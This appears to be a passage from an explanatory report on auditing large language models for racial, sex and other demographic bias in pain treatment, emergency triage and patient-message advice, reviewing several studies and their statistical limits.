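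Commercial servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding, which can be enough to change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. Bellibatlu and colleagues found the same problem on their own machine. When it handled one request at a time at temperature zero, 20 identical calls always produced identical texts, but the texts varied in 4 of 12 tests when it was also handling other requests.

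A temperature of zero also changes what the auditor is testing. A label that moves the probability of an opioid from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the decision, but a much larger move from 0.51 to 0.99 doesn't change it. At temperature zero, GPT-3 would have treated all the patients in *Q-Pain*, but with ordinary random sampling it would have refused treatment to Black women slightly more often than to white men. An auditor should use the same temperature as the hospital.

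Another option is to run each case five times and take the majority answer. This reduced the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a drop of 39% (confidence interval 18% to 64%). Voting helps most when a model is nearly consistent. If the probability of an opioid is 0.10, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, and two majority votes disagree only 1.7% of the time. At 0.40, voting reduces disagreement only from 48% to 43%, and at 0.50 it makes no difference. Voting also requires five times as many runs, and the result applies only to a hospital that uses the model in the same way.

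### Pain cases given to 17 models

Young and Matthews applied several of these methods in November 2026, in the widest-ranging comparison of models on pain treatment so far. They began with six short cases of acute pain and four open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating. Two models repeated that number every time, and the other two repeated it in 83% and 61% of their answers. A model that copies the patient's rating can't show bias in judging the pain, so the researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a leg.

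They then tested 17 models in 24 configurations, running some models under different settings. The open-weight models ranged from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, small enough for a laptop, to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The commercial models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every configuration answered the six cases, and 17 of the 24 also answered the 50 open cases from *Q-Pain*. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment.

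The researchers compared seven identities with a white man who had the same case, which produced 58,080 answers and 1,386 comparisons. None of the comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

When the researchers corrected only for the seven identities within each set of results, six differences remained, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than white men's. With its reasoning mode on, it also offered Black men an opioid 10.3 percentage points more often. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have taught models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this.

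### Names instead of labels

If words like "Black" make models answer more carefully, a test that uses only explicit labels could miss a bias that would appear with real patients, whose notes may suggest race only through a name. The researchers therefore ran each case in two versions, one with an explicit description, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", and one with only a name and age, such as "Lakisha Washington, 38". They used two names for each identity in their own cases and ten in the *Q-Pain* cases.

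Using names instead of race labels did not reveal a hidden bias. On the *Q-Pain* cases, Black patients' average pain rating was higher than white patients' in 15 of 17 configurations with labels and in 12 of 17 with names. The typical difference was only 0.03 points with labels and 0.02 with names. These counts are weak evidence of a general tendency, because models trained on similar data are likely to behave alike.

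The results for Google's Gemma 3 12B show the risk of using only one name per group. When patients were named, the model rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Most of the gap came from one of the two white men, Greg Baker, whose average rating was 7.67. The other, Todd Walsh, averaged 7.77, within the range of 7.73 to 7.83 for everyone else. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the audit, the model would have appeared to favour all seven other groups. The researchers did not test whether the difference between the two names was statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

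Names also suggest age and social class, and nobody checked which race the models associated with each name. Pronouns in the *Q-Pain* cases still revealed the patient's sex, so the audit tested names as a substitute for race labels more thoroughly than for sex labels.

### Matching the random numbers

Young and Matthews also ran both versions of a case with the same seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. Two runs with the same seed should make similar choices unless the edit matters. In the first set of tests with explicit labels, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer about a strong opioid in 17.9% of pairs when the researchers repeated a prompt with a new seed, in only 5.7% when they changed the identity but kept the seed, and in 19.3% when they changed both.

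Only the 19.3% can be compared with the floor, because the flip-rate formula assumes that the two runs are independent. The 5.7% therefore does not show that changing the patient's race made the model steadier. Using the same seed can remove some irrelevant flips, which makes a signed test more sensitive, but it had little or no effect in 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed.

On the *Q-Pain* cases with different seeds, changing the identity altered answers more often than repeating the prompt did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula predicts an excess of this size if the label moved every case's probability by 7 points (0.07² is about 0.005). The average differences in each direction are therefore better evidence that the models treated the groups alike.

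### Showing that a difference is small

An audit may find no statistically significant difference only because it was too small. An equivalence test shows whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The auditor chooses a margin and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the two groups count as equivalent.

For pain ratings, Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point, half the change that patients with chronic pain typically consider important. All 574 differences in their main panel were within that margin. They acknowledge that one point is generous for a test of bias, so they also tried narrower margins. All 238 differences on the *Q-Pain* cases were within half a point, and 237 were within a quarter. These included DeepSeek's higher ratings for Black men, a difference that was statistically detectable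 but too small to matter much.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. The table shows how many of the 238 differences on the *Q-Pain* cases were equivalent at each margin.

| Outcome | Within 10 percentage points | Within 5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Offered an opioid | 229 | 170 |
| Offered the high dose | 222 | 118 |

Ten percentage points is a wide margin for a treatment decision. The gap between men and women in the emergency department study was 11 points, so a model could have a gap nearly that large and still pass. With the narrower margin, the audit could not establish equivalence for half of the dose comparisons. The first set of tests, which used only six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

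The choice of cases also made it hard to detect differences between groups in opioid offers. An opioid is the right answer in all 50 *Q-Pain* cases, and 9 of the 17 configurations offered one to at least 95% of the white men, leaving little room to offer more to anyone else. Because no case calls for withholding opioids, the cases also can't show whether a model wrongly gives them to some groups. In the first tests, Llama 3.2 3B gave every patient with the same case the same pain rating, so those equal ratings are not informative either.

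The study as a whole has other limits. An LLM drafted the six acute-pain cases, and no clinician reviewed them. The *Q-Pain* cases have been public since 2021, so some models may have seen them in training. All the prompts were short, in English and without a full medical record. The models had to answer in a fixed format that left little room to explain their reasoning. The researchers wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results. The commercial models were small or fast models from 2025, so the strongest current models might behave differently.

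### Larger differences between models than between patients

The choice of model affected treatment far more than the patient's identity did. The table shows results for some of the configurations on the *Q-Pain* cases with explicit labels. The last column shows the largest percentage-point change in opioid offers when another identity replaced the white man.

| Configuration | White man's pain rating | Offered an opioid | Offered the high dose | Largest change with identity |
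|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, compressed | 7.51 | 74% | 6% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 16-bit | 7.51 | 76% | 31% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.73 | 99% | 93% | −0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.59 | 97% | 26% | −2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.61 | 91% | 33% | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.30 | 95% | 50% | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 7.59 | 97% | 11% | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 7.96 | 84% | 8% | +10.3 |

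The same white man received the high dose in 6% of answers from one model and 93% from another. The clinician who wrote the cases chose the low dose every time. The share of answers that matched the clinician's choice of both drug and dose ranged from 5% for Llama 3.2 3B to 85% for DeepSeek with reasoning off. A high dose could be appropriate for some of these patients, so a mismatch is not necessarily bad care.

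Results also depended on how a model was run. One of the two versions of Gemma 3 was 16-bit, and the other was compressed to run on a small computer. They rated pain identically, but the 16-bit version recommended the high dose to white men five times as often as the compressed version. Compression may not be the cause, because the two versions also ran on different software with differently formatted prompts. In DeepSeek, turning on the reasoning mode raised pain ratings but reduced opioid offers.

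A hospital that audited DeepSeek with reasoning off would have found that a patient's identity had almost no effect on opioid offers. With reasoning on, the model offered Black men opioids 10 percentage points more often than white men. The hospital would therefore need to repeat the audit after any such change in settings, even if the model's name stayed the same.

### Why other pain audits disagree

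Two other audits of pain treatment had different results. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports that GPT-4 and Gemini suggested the same opioid treatment regardless of race or sex. The researchers tested each of 40 real patient cases with every combination of race and sex. According to Young and Matthews, the study did not measure how often the models gave different answers to identical input, so it is unclear how small a difference it could have detected.

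In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger audit. They gave ten LLMs 34 versions of each of 1,000 acute pain cases, half of them in cancer patients, and collected 3.4 million answers. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the models recommended more or stronger opioids for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and also rated them at high risk of addiction. The models also gave higher risk scores to patients labelled low-income or unemployed, but recommended fewer opioids for them.

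For Black patients, this result is in the same direction as the small differences Young and Matthews found, and opposite to the human pattern. But "favoured" may be the wrong word, because more opioids could correct undertreatment or expose patients to unnecessary risk, and a label of likely addiction could lead the next doctor to distrust a patient's report of pain. Young and Matthews did not ask their models about addiction risk, so a model could have treated every group's pain equally in their audit while rating some patients as more likely to become addicted.

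## Emergency cases with only the patient's identity changed

A patient's stated identity could affect how long they wait in an emergency department, whether they get a scan and whether a doctor looks for a psychological cause. Mahmud Omar and colleagues, who also ran the pain audit with 3.4 million answers, tested nine LLMs on these decisions in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They used 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*. Each case had one version with no identity label and 31 with labels such as "Black", "high-income", "unhoused" or "bisexual". The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

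The models answered four multiple-choice questions about each version:

- Is the case urgent or non-urgent?
- Does the patient need no further tests, basic tests such as blood work, simple imaging such as an X-ray, or advanced imaging such as a CT or MRI scan?
- Should the patient go home, stay for observation, move to a ward or go to intensive care?
- Does the patient need a mental-health assessment?

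The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment when the patient was labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* adds that they recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, these differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

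The most widely repeated figure is about mental health assessments. TechTarget reports that the models recommended them for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives the same figure as a comparison with other groups of patients. The difference matters because a model could recommend more assessments than doctors judged necessary and still treat every group alike.

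### How large the differences were

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, gives more detail about the size of the effects. It used 500 synthetic cases, 23 labels and nine models. For each model, the researchers calculated how far each labelled group's average answer was from the unlabelled version's, on a scale from 0 to 100%, and averaged these gaps. The table shows the range of these averages across the models, and the direction of the main effects in the pooled results from all nine.

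| Decision | Average gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% to 2.3% | More urgent for Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients |
| Further tests | 0.3% to 1.2% | More for high-income patients, fewer for low-income patients |
| Level of care | 1.0% to 2.4% | Higher for Arab, Middle Eastern, Black, unhoused and transgender patients |
| Mental-health assessment | 2.2% to 25.0% | More often for gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender and unhoused patients |

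The urgency gaps are small enough that chance could explain much of them. The calculation ignores direction, so random variation alone produces a positive gap. If a model's answer changed in 8.7% of repeated runs, as the main agent's did in *Instability Floors*, the expected gap with 500 cases would be about 1% even if the labels had no effect. In the pooled results, which account for direction, the labels in the first row made an "urgent" answer 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely.

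A gap of 25% is too large to be due to chance. Two doctors also reviewed the cases in which adding a label led at least five of the nine models to recommend a mental-health assessment, and they found no medical reason for the assessment. One of these patients was a 45-year-old who had hurt their lower back lifting a heavy box.

The models recommended an assessment for that patient whether the label was gay, bisexual, transgender or heterosexual. Part of the effect may therefore come from mentioning sexuality at all, which is unusual in a note about a back injury. This probably does not explain the whole effect, because across all cases the models recommended assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones.

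Omar and colleagues did not measure the instability floor in the 2024 version. Measuring it would not have been enough to separate the effect of an identity from the effect of adding an unexpected detail. To do that, an auditor also needs to test labels that should not matter, such as "left-handed", or compare two labels of the same kind, such as "gay" and "heterosexual".

The researchers also challenged GPT-4o on 40 cases in which it had recommended an assessment only for the labelled patient, and it withdrew the recommendation in 24. These reversals are weak evidence about why it made the recommendations, because an LLM may also abandon a sound answer when a user questions it.

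Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and 32 labels. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental-health assessment in all 500 cases, so its recommendation did not depend on the patient's symptoms. GPT-4o had recommended one in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups.

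In *FairMedQA* (2025), which tests models on medical questions, GPT-5 was the least biased model, and its accuracy differed by only three percentage points between groups. The two results are compatible because *FairMedQA* scores answers as right or wrong, and a model that can identify the right answer may be less likely to change it when the label changes. Whether to offer a mental-health assessment is more a matter of judgement, so a label can more easily influence the answer.

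### Sex swaps in five models

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used emergency records from a Boston hospital to write 9,346 pairs of short cases, each with the patient's complaint, vital signs, medical history and medication. The two versions in a pair differed in the patient's sex and first name. Five LLMs assigned each version an ESI level at temperature zero.

When the two levels differed, Young and Matthews call the result under-triage of the sex given the less urgent level. But the difference shows only that one version of the patient was rated less urgent than the other, and either level could be the right one. If the differences are random, the ratio of cases where the woman received the less urgent level to cases where the man did should be close to 1.

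The fourth column of the table, calculated from the study's figures, shows the share of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent minus the share in which the man was.

| Model | Flip rate | Female-to-male ratio | Net shift against women (percentage points) | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 0.5% |
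| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | 63.5% |

Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but its flips were split almost evenly, with slightly more going against men than women. DeepSeek changed its answer much less often, but when it did, it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. The ratios for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

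Before running the models, Young and Matthews decided to attribute any flip rate below 5% to random variation. All five models exceeded that threshold, and the researchers concluded that all were sensitive to gender. But they measured the instability floor only for Gemini, which gave a different level in 2 of 499 repeated cases (0.4%). They also ran that check on a different company's servers from the main test.

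The last column of the table suggests that 5% is far too low for some of the other models. For that column, the researchers deleted the line with the patient's name, age and sex and replaced the remaining pronouns with "they". The two versions of a case should then be identical or nearly so, and any flips should be random. If so, the floor is about 12% for DeepSeek, 13.5% for Mistral and 63.5% for Nemotron. A few gendered words may have survived elsewhere in the text, but they could hardly explain numbers this large. Deleting the line also changed the prompt, so the floors for the full cases could differ somewhat.

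DeepSeek and Gemini had almost the same flip rate, but for different reasons. DeepSeek's rate barely changed when the researchers removed the patient's identity, so most of its flips were probably noise. Its bias showed only in the direction of the flips, where the ratio was 2.15 with the identity and 1.00 without it. The small change in its flip rate fits the flip-rate formula, which predicts that a shift of 4.4 percentage points in every case would raise the rate by only 0.2 points. Gemini was very steady until the name and sex changed, so its flips were mostly real responses to the edit, but they largely cancelled out.

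Young and Matthews also tried changing only the sex or only the name. For DeepSeek, changing the sex alone gave a ratio of 1.57 and changing the name alone gave 1.02, so the word for the patient's sex mattered more than the name. Gemini's results are harder to trust. Its flip rate was 19.2% when only the sex changed and 18.5% when only the name changed, both higher than when the two changed together. The rate was 18.0% when the researchers removed the name and sex but kept the age. All three tests ran on different servers from the original cases, which alone could explain why such different edits gave similar flip rates.

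The bias against women was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 of these pairs and the man less urgent in 10, a ratio of 9.1. Gemini's ratio was 4.83. A hospital could easily miss this bias if it compared groups of patients, because among those DeepSeek put at the same level, the share admitted to hospital never differed between women and men by more than 1.3 percentage points.

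### Prompts meant to reduce bias

Telling a model to ignore demographics worked poorly. The instruction left DeepSeek's ratio at 2.12 and raised the flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano to 34.3% and 38.1%. Young and Matthews interpret the increases as greater sensitivity to gender, but the longer prompt may have made the models' answers less consistent in general.

Asking the five models to reason step by step raised the flip rates of four of them. When prompted this way, the fifth, Gemini, put 93% of patients at level 1, the most urgent.

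Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that step-by-step reasoning reduced bias. They tested seven models, most of them older, on real emergency cases. Each case had 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Their reasoning prompt included detailed triage guidelines, which may explain the different result.

The direction of the bias was different too. Without the reasoning prompt, three of the seven models gave women significantly more urgent levels than men, and none did the reverse. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o mini's average level was 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for white men. Lee and colleagues write that white men were consistently the lowest priority, but their table shows this for only three of the seven models, and in one of those three, white men tied with Asian men. An auditor therefore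 can't assume that a new model will have the same bias as an older one, or even a bias in the same direction.

### The same headache in a man and a woman

Changing a patient's sex can change a model's diagnosis as well as its triage decision. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a patient with a constant headache for two weeks, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, and varied only the age and sex. Three models each answered every version 30 times, choosing between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The table shows how often they chose the emergency room.

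| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man or woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Thirty runs per version give a good estimate of each model's probabilities, and Claude's drop from 97% to 7% is far too large to be noise. But all the runs concern one patient, so they don't show how often the models would treat men and women differently across other complaints.

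According to Wong, the models chose a diagnosis that is more common in young women and then rated the cases as less urgent because of it. The diagnosis, idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), is a rise in pressure around the brain without a tumour or other known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mainly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini named IIH for every woman aged 25 or 38 but for only 27% of the 38-year-old men. At 65, when IIH is rare, Gemini did not name it for any patient, and the difference between the sexes disappeared.

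A diagnosis of IIH does not fully explain which patients the models sent to the emergency room. Gemini also named IIH for 77% of the 25-year-old men. Claude named it for all of them, yet sent almost all of them to the emergency room. Claude also diagnosed IIH in 87% of the 38-year-old women and sent every one to the emergency room. Claude's answers for the young men were distinctive in that 97% also listed a possible tumour or other mass. But mentioning a mass does not explain Gemini's decisions, since Gemini mentioned one for 87% of the young women and sent none of them.

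The models gave the diagnosis and the recommendation in the same answer, so the study can't show that one caused the other. An auditor could test this by stating the diagnosis in the prompt and then changing the patient's sex. If the gap disappeared, Wong's explanation would be much stronger. If it remained, the models would be responding to sex in some other way.

### When a sex difference is justified

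Lee and colleagues assumed that a patient's sex should never change the triage level, because the ESI guidelines have no separate rules for men and women. They acknowledge that sex can sometimes justify a different decision. For example, a woman of childbearing age with lower abdominal pain might have an ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding, so it would be appropriate for a model to rate her as more urgent than a man with the same pain.

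Wong's case is harder because the patient's sex makes a tumour, the more frightening diagnosis, less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring all other causes, that among young adults with these symptoms, ten men and 70 women have IIH, while ten men and ten women have a tumour. The chance of a tumour is then 50% for a man and 12.5% for a woman. A model that rates a tumour as less likely in a woman reflects a real difference in how common IIH is in men and women.

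Whether the woman can wait depends on how much harm the delay would do under each diagnosis. Suppose waiting for an appointment does 10 units of harm to a patient with a tumour and 2 to a patient with IIH, and an emergency visit is worthwhile when the expected harm of waiting exceeds 5. The expected harm is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 for the man and 0.125 × 10 + 0.875 × 2 = 3 for the woman. Sending only the man to the emergency room would then be epidemiologically sound and would spare many women an unnecessary visit.

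Now suppose that waiting does 8 units of harm to a patient with IIH. The expected harm becomes 9 for the man and 8.25 for the woman, so both should go. The model's statistics about the disease would be as accurate as before, but using them to keep the woman at home would be unsafe.

Wong argues that the second version is closer to the truth, because untreated IIH can permanently damage sight and both diagnoses need urgent investigation. The models' severity ratings, between 7 and 9 out of 10 for both sexes, support this. But Wong did not ask any clinicians to judge the case, and accepts that the study cannot show whether the men's or the women's rate is closer to correct. Many answers that recommended an appointment for a woman also told her to get one promptly. The models had only three options, so they could not recommend a same-day eye clinic, for example.

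A lower chance of disease is an especially poor reason for delay when the disease is more dangerous to the people who do get it. Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died more than twice as often as men of the same age. The lower rate of heart attacks in young women than in young men is therefore a poor justification for how DeepSeek and Gemini handled chest pain.

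The results by age also count against that justification. Men's and women's risks of heart disease become more similar in old age, so a model following the epidemiology should treat older men and women more alike. But Gemini's ratio of flips against women rose from 0.91 in patients under 45 to 2.13 in those 65 and over. These ratios cover all complaints, so they are only indirect evidence about chest pain.

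### Teams of models

Some developers have a team of LLMs discuss each case before deciding, in the hope that the members will correct one another's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also removes bias. They wrote 120 cases from real emergency records and varied the patient's race. Each team had five copies of one model, which first answered separately and then debated for two rounds. The researchers tried four arrangements, from one in which every member could read all the others' answers to a chain in which each read only the answer of the member before it. A final step combined the five answers into one decision.

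The table shows the results for Black and white versions of the same patient. The first two columns give the number of flips in the members' separate answers, out of 1,440 comparisons per model. The last column shows how many ESI levels more urgent the Black version was rated after the debate, on average, across the four arrangements.

| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Gap in the team's decision |
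|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 99 | 11 | 0.039 to 0.061 |
| Mistral | 127 | 26 | 0.019 to 0.069 |
| MedGemma | 93 | 24 | 0.039 to 0.058 |
| Qwen3 | 80 | 25 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 0.025 to 0.042 |

On average, the models rated the Black version as more urgent in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 by one level. The 20 results are not independent, because they all use the same 120 cases, and a handful of borderline patients could produce much of the gap. Even so, the researchers ran each combination three times, and the gap did not reverse in any of the 60 runs.

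Discussion could not correct the bias because all five members had seen the same label and had the same tendency. In one case, three members rated the Black version one level more urgent than the white version. The other two gave both versions the same level at first, then switched to agree with the majority. The team's decision looked unanimous, and someone reading only that decision would not have known that the white version had received a different level.

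Wang and colleagues offer weak evidence for their further claim that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies its bias. The members answer separately before any discussion, so the arrangement can't affect those answers, yet Mistral's gap at that stage ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements. Chance alone can therefore produce differences as large as those the researchers attribute to the arrangements.

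Removing the words for race just before the final step changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the members' triage levels already reflected the label. Asking every member to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. Never showing the members the patient's race made the two versions identical, so the gap was zero by definition, with almost no change in accuracy. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each member a version with a different race and have the members debate, partly because real notes can reveal race in ways that are hard to delete.

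### Whether more urgent care is a harm

Omar, Lee and Wang all found models that gave some minority patients more urgent care, whereas nurses tend to under-triage these patients. The extra urgency may not be bad for them. The models in *Disparity Laundering* tended to under-triage everyone, and for four of the five models, the level given to the Black version of a patient was on average slightly closer to the nurse's choice. If the nurses had underestimated how sick some Black patients were, the extra urgency might have been even more accurate than this comparison suggests.

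Wang and colleagues argue that a shift in triage level based on identity is harmful in either direction, because care then depends on who the patient is instead of what the patient needs. They also point to its practical consequences. Triage levels set the order in which patients are seen, so a patient who moves from level 3 to level 2 passes everyone still at level 3, including any Black patients whose notes don't mention their race. Patients who move up unnecessarily may also get tests and admissions that carry risks.

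Extra urgency for Black patients corrects under-triage only if it goes to the patients who were under-triaged. Suppose nurses under-triaged ten of 100 Black patients, and the race label leads a model to move five of the 100 up a level. If those five are among the ten, the model has corrected half of the nurses' mistakes. But the label is most likely to change the decision for patients who were already borderline in the model, and the nurses may have assigned all five of them to the right level.

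A hospital that finds it is under-triaging Black patients would do better to identify which complaints and symptoms its nurses underrate and correct those ratings. It could measure the effect of that change and explain the change to patients. Nobody chose the size of the models' response to the label, and it could shrink or reverse in the next version.

GPT-5 rated several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them, so "more care" is also too simple a description of what the models recommended. A patient might see a doctor sooner and still not get the scan that would find the problem. Omar and colleagues warn that an unneeded mental-health referral can stigmatise the patient and draw attention away from a physical illness. In one of their cases, a 70-year-old had severe chest pain with a physical cause. At least five of the nine models recommended a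 mental-health assessment for that patient when the label was gay, Black or unhoused, but not when there was no label. To find out whether such a label ever carries useful medical information, researchers have to compare the models' choices with what happened to real patients, as they have for homelessness and psychiatric history.

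## Typing errors, tone and paraphrase in patient messages

Some health care facilities already use LLMs to sort patient messages, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. These messages are less tidy than the emergency cases in the audits above. Patients misspell words, add stray spaces, hedge and exclaim, and none of this should change the advice they get.

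In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a patient's message is written changes a model's output. They used 61 questions from invented cancer patients, each with a short medical record, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer health questions. They left out conditions specific to one sex. In one case, a 51-year-old woman on immunotherapy for melanoma asks whether a new rash on her arms and legs is a side effect.

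The researchers made nine edited versions of every message. A small LLM, Llama 3 8B, changed the gender and the tone, and simple text-processing rules made the other edits. In the uncertain version, the woman only thinks she has a rash. In the colourful version, she begins with "Oh god". Four models then replied to each version three times: GPT-4, a large and a small version of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical LLM. Llama 3 8B read the replies and extracted the answers to three questions:

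- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient come to a clinic or emergency department?
- Does the patient need a test, a referral or some other medical resource?

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often answers changed after each edit than between repeated runs of the original message. The "less care" columns count only changes towards staying at home.

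| Edit | Manage at home: any change | Manage at home: less care | Visit: any change | Visit: less care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Full stops become exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Letters added or replaced (3% of characters) | 7.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
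| Extra spaces or line breaks (1.5% of positions) | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The models' ordinary randomness does not explain these figures, because the comparison is with repeated runs. Changes towards self-management rose by 1.0 to 6.5 points. MIT News reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions, but that range covers changed answers in both directions.

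For seven of the nine edits, changes from "visit" to "no visit" rose by more than changes overall. This can happen if changes from "no visit" to "visit" became rarer than in the repeated runs, so the edits seem to have pushed the models towards keeping patients at home. Among cases that clinicians had also answered, the rate at which models withdrew visits from patients who needed them rose by 1.1 to 3.6 points. Gourabathina and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as "overall brittleness" and do not claim that any particular edit will reliably push advice in one direction.

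The typing errors were more frequent than most patients' would be. Changing 3% of characters puts an error in roughly every sixth or seventh word, whereas *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* cites research suggesting that only about 14% of health searches contain any typing error.

The researchers also tested diagnosis, using 1,333 exam-style cases presented either as written or through a simulated conversation with a patient. Accuracy fell after every edit. The average fall was 7.5 points for the written cases and between 6.9 and 7.6 for the three conversational formats. These figures do not support the researchers' view that the problem is worse in conversation.

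### The larger effect reported for women

Most of the edits changed the models' advice about clinic visits more often for women than for men, and the models wrongly told more women not to come in. Extra spaces led to about 7 percentage points more errors for women. Several edits changed the advice about managing at home more often for men, but wrong changes towards staying at home were still more common for women.

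This is a comparison between groups, and the women may have had more borderline complaints, for which advice changes more easily. A paired test would add the same stray spaces to a woman's message and to a copy with the gender swapped. The researchers applied each edit separately, so they could not run this test.

Gourabathina and colleagues also removed all the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The most accurate model was right only 55% of the time, but the advice still differed between the patients a model guessed were men and those it guessed were women. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it had guessed were women. The researchers infer that a model's perception of gender influences its advice. But the urgency of a case could also influence the guess, if the model associates emergencies with men.

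### Medical students and doctors given the same edits

A change in a model's advice is less worrying if a doctor would make the same change. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, therefore gave edited cases to people as well as to four LLMs. The dataset contains 800 texts based on 200 cases. Half of the cases are patient messages from the same two sources, each in its original form and in four edited versions: gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain language added and colourful language added. The other half are exam-style cases, which the researchers also used AI to rewrite as conversations and summaries. The human "clinicians" were 36 American medical students, some in their first year. Three students judged each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

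Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that gender and tone affected the models more than the students. Their evidence is mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original cases predict the answers to the edited ones. It is a poor measure of stability when the answers hardly vary. Suppose a model recommends a test for all 100 patients in both versions. None of its answers changed, but its mutual information is zero because there is no variation to predict. Students who recommended a test for half the patients and changed ten answers in each direction would score 0.19, so they would look more stable than the model despite changing a fifth of their answers. The models in MedPerturb were close to the model in this example, since they almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a medical resource.

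The students also reacted strongly to the colourful tone. On the cancer messages, the students' majority answer about managing at home matched the models' majority answer in 38% of the original cases and 94% of the colourful ones. The researchers attribute the rise to fewer recommendations to manage at home. Most of the models had almost never recommended it for the original messages, so the students' answers must have changed in about half of the cases.

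Those changes may have been sensible. In one original message, a woman with advanced bowel cancer says she almost passed out when she got up. In the colourful version, she is badly frightened and asks whether she should go to the emergency room. In the uncertain version, she is no longer sure she nearly passed out and suggests low blood pressure as a cause. Both edits alter the clinical information as well as the tone. They also add a lot of text. The uncertain versions of the Reddit posts were 62% longer than the originals.

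The AI-generated summaries affected the students far more than they affected the models. After reading a summary, students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and recommended medical resources 20% less. One likely reason is that the summaries left out information, such as the patient's age and some physical examination findings in one skin case.

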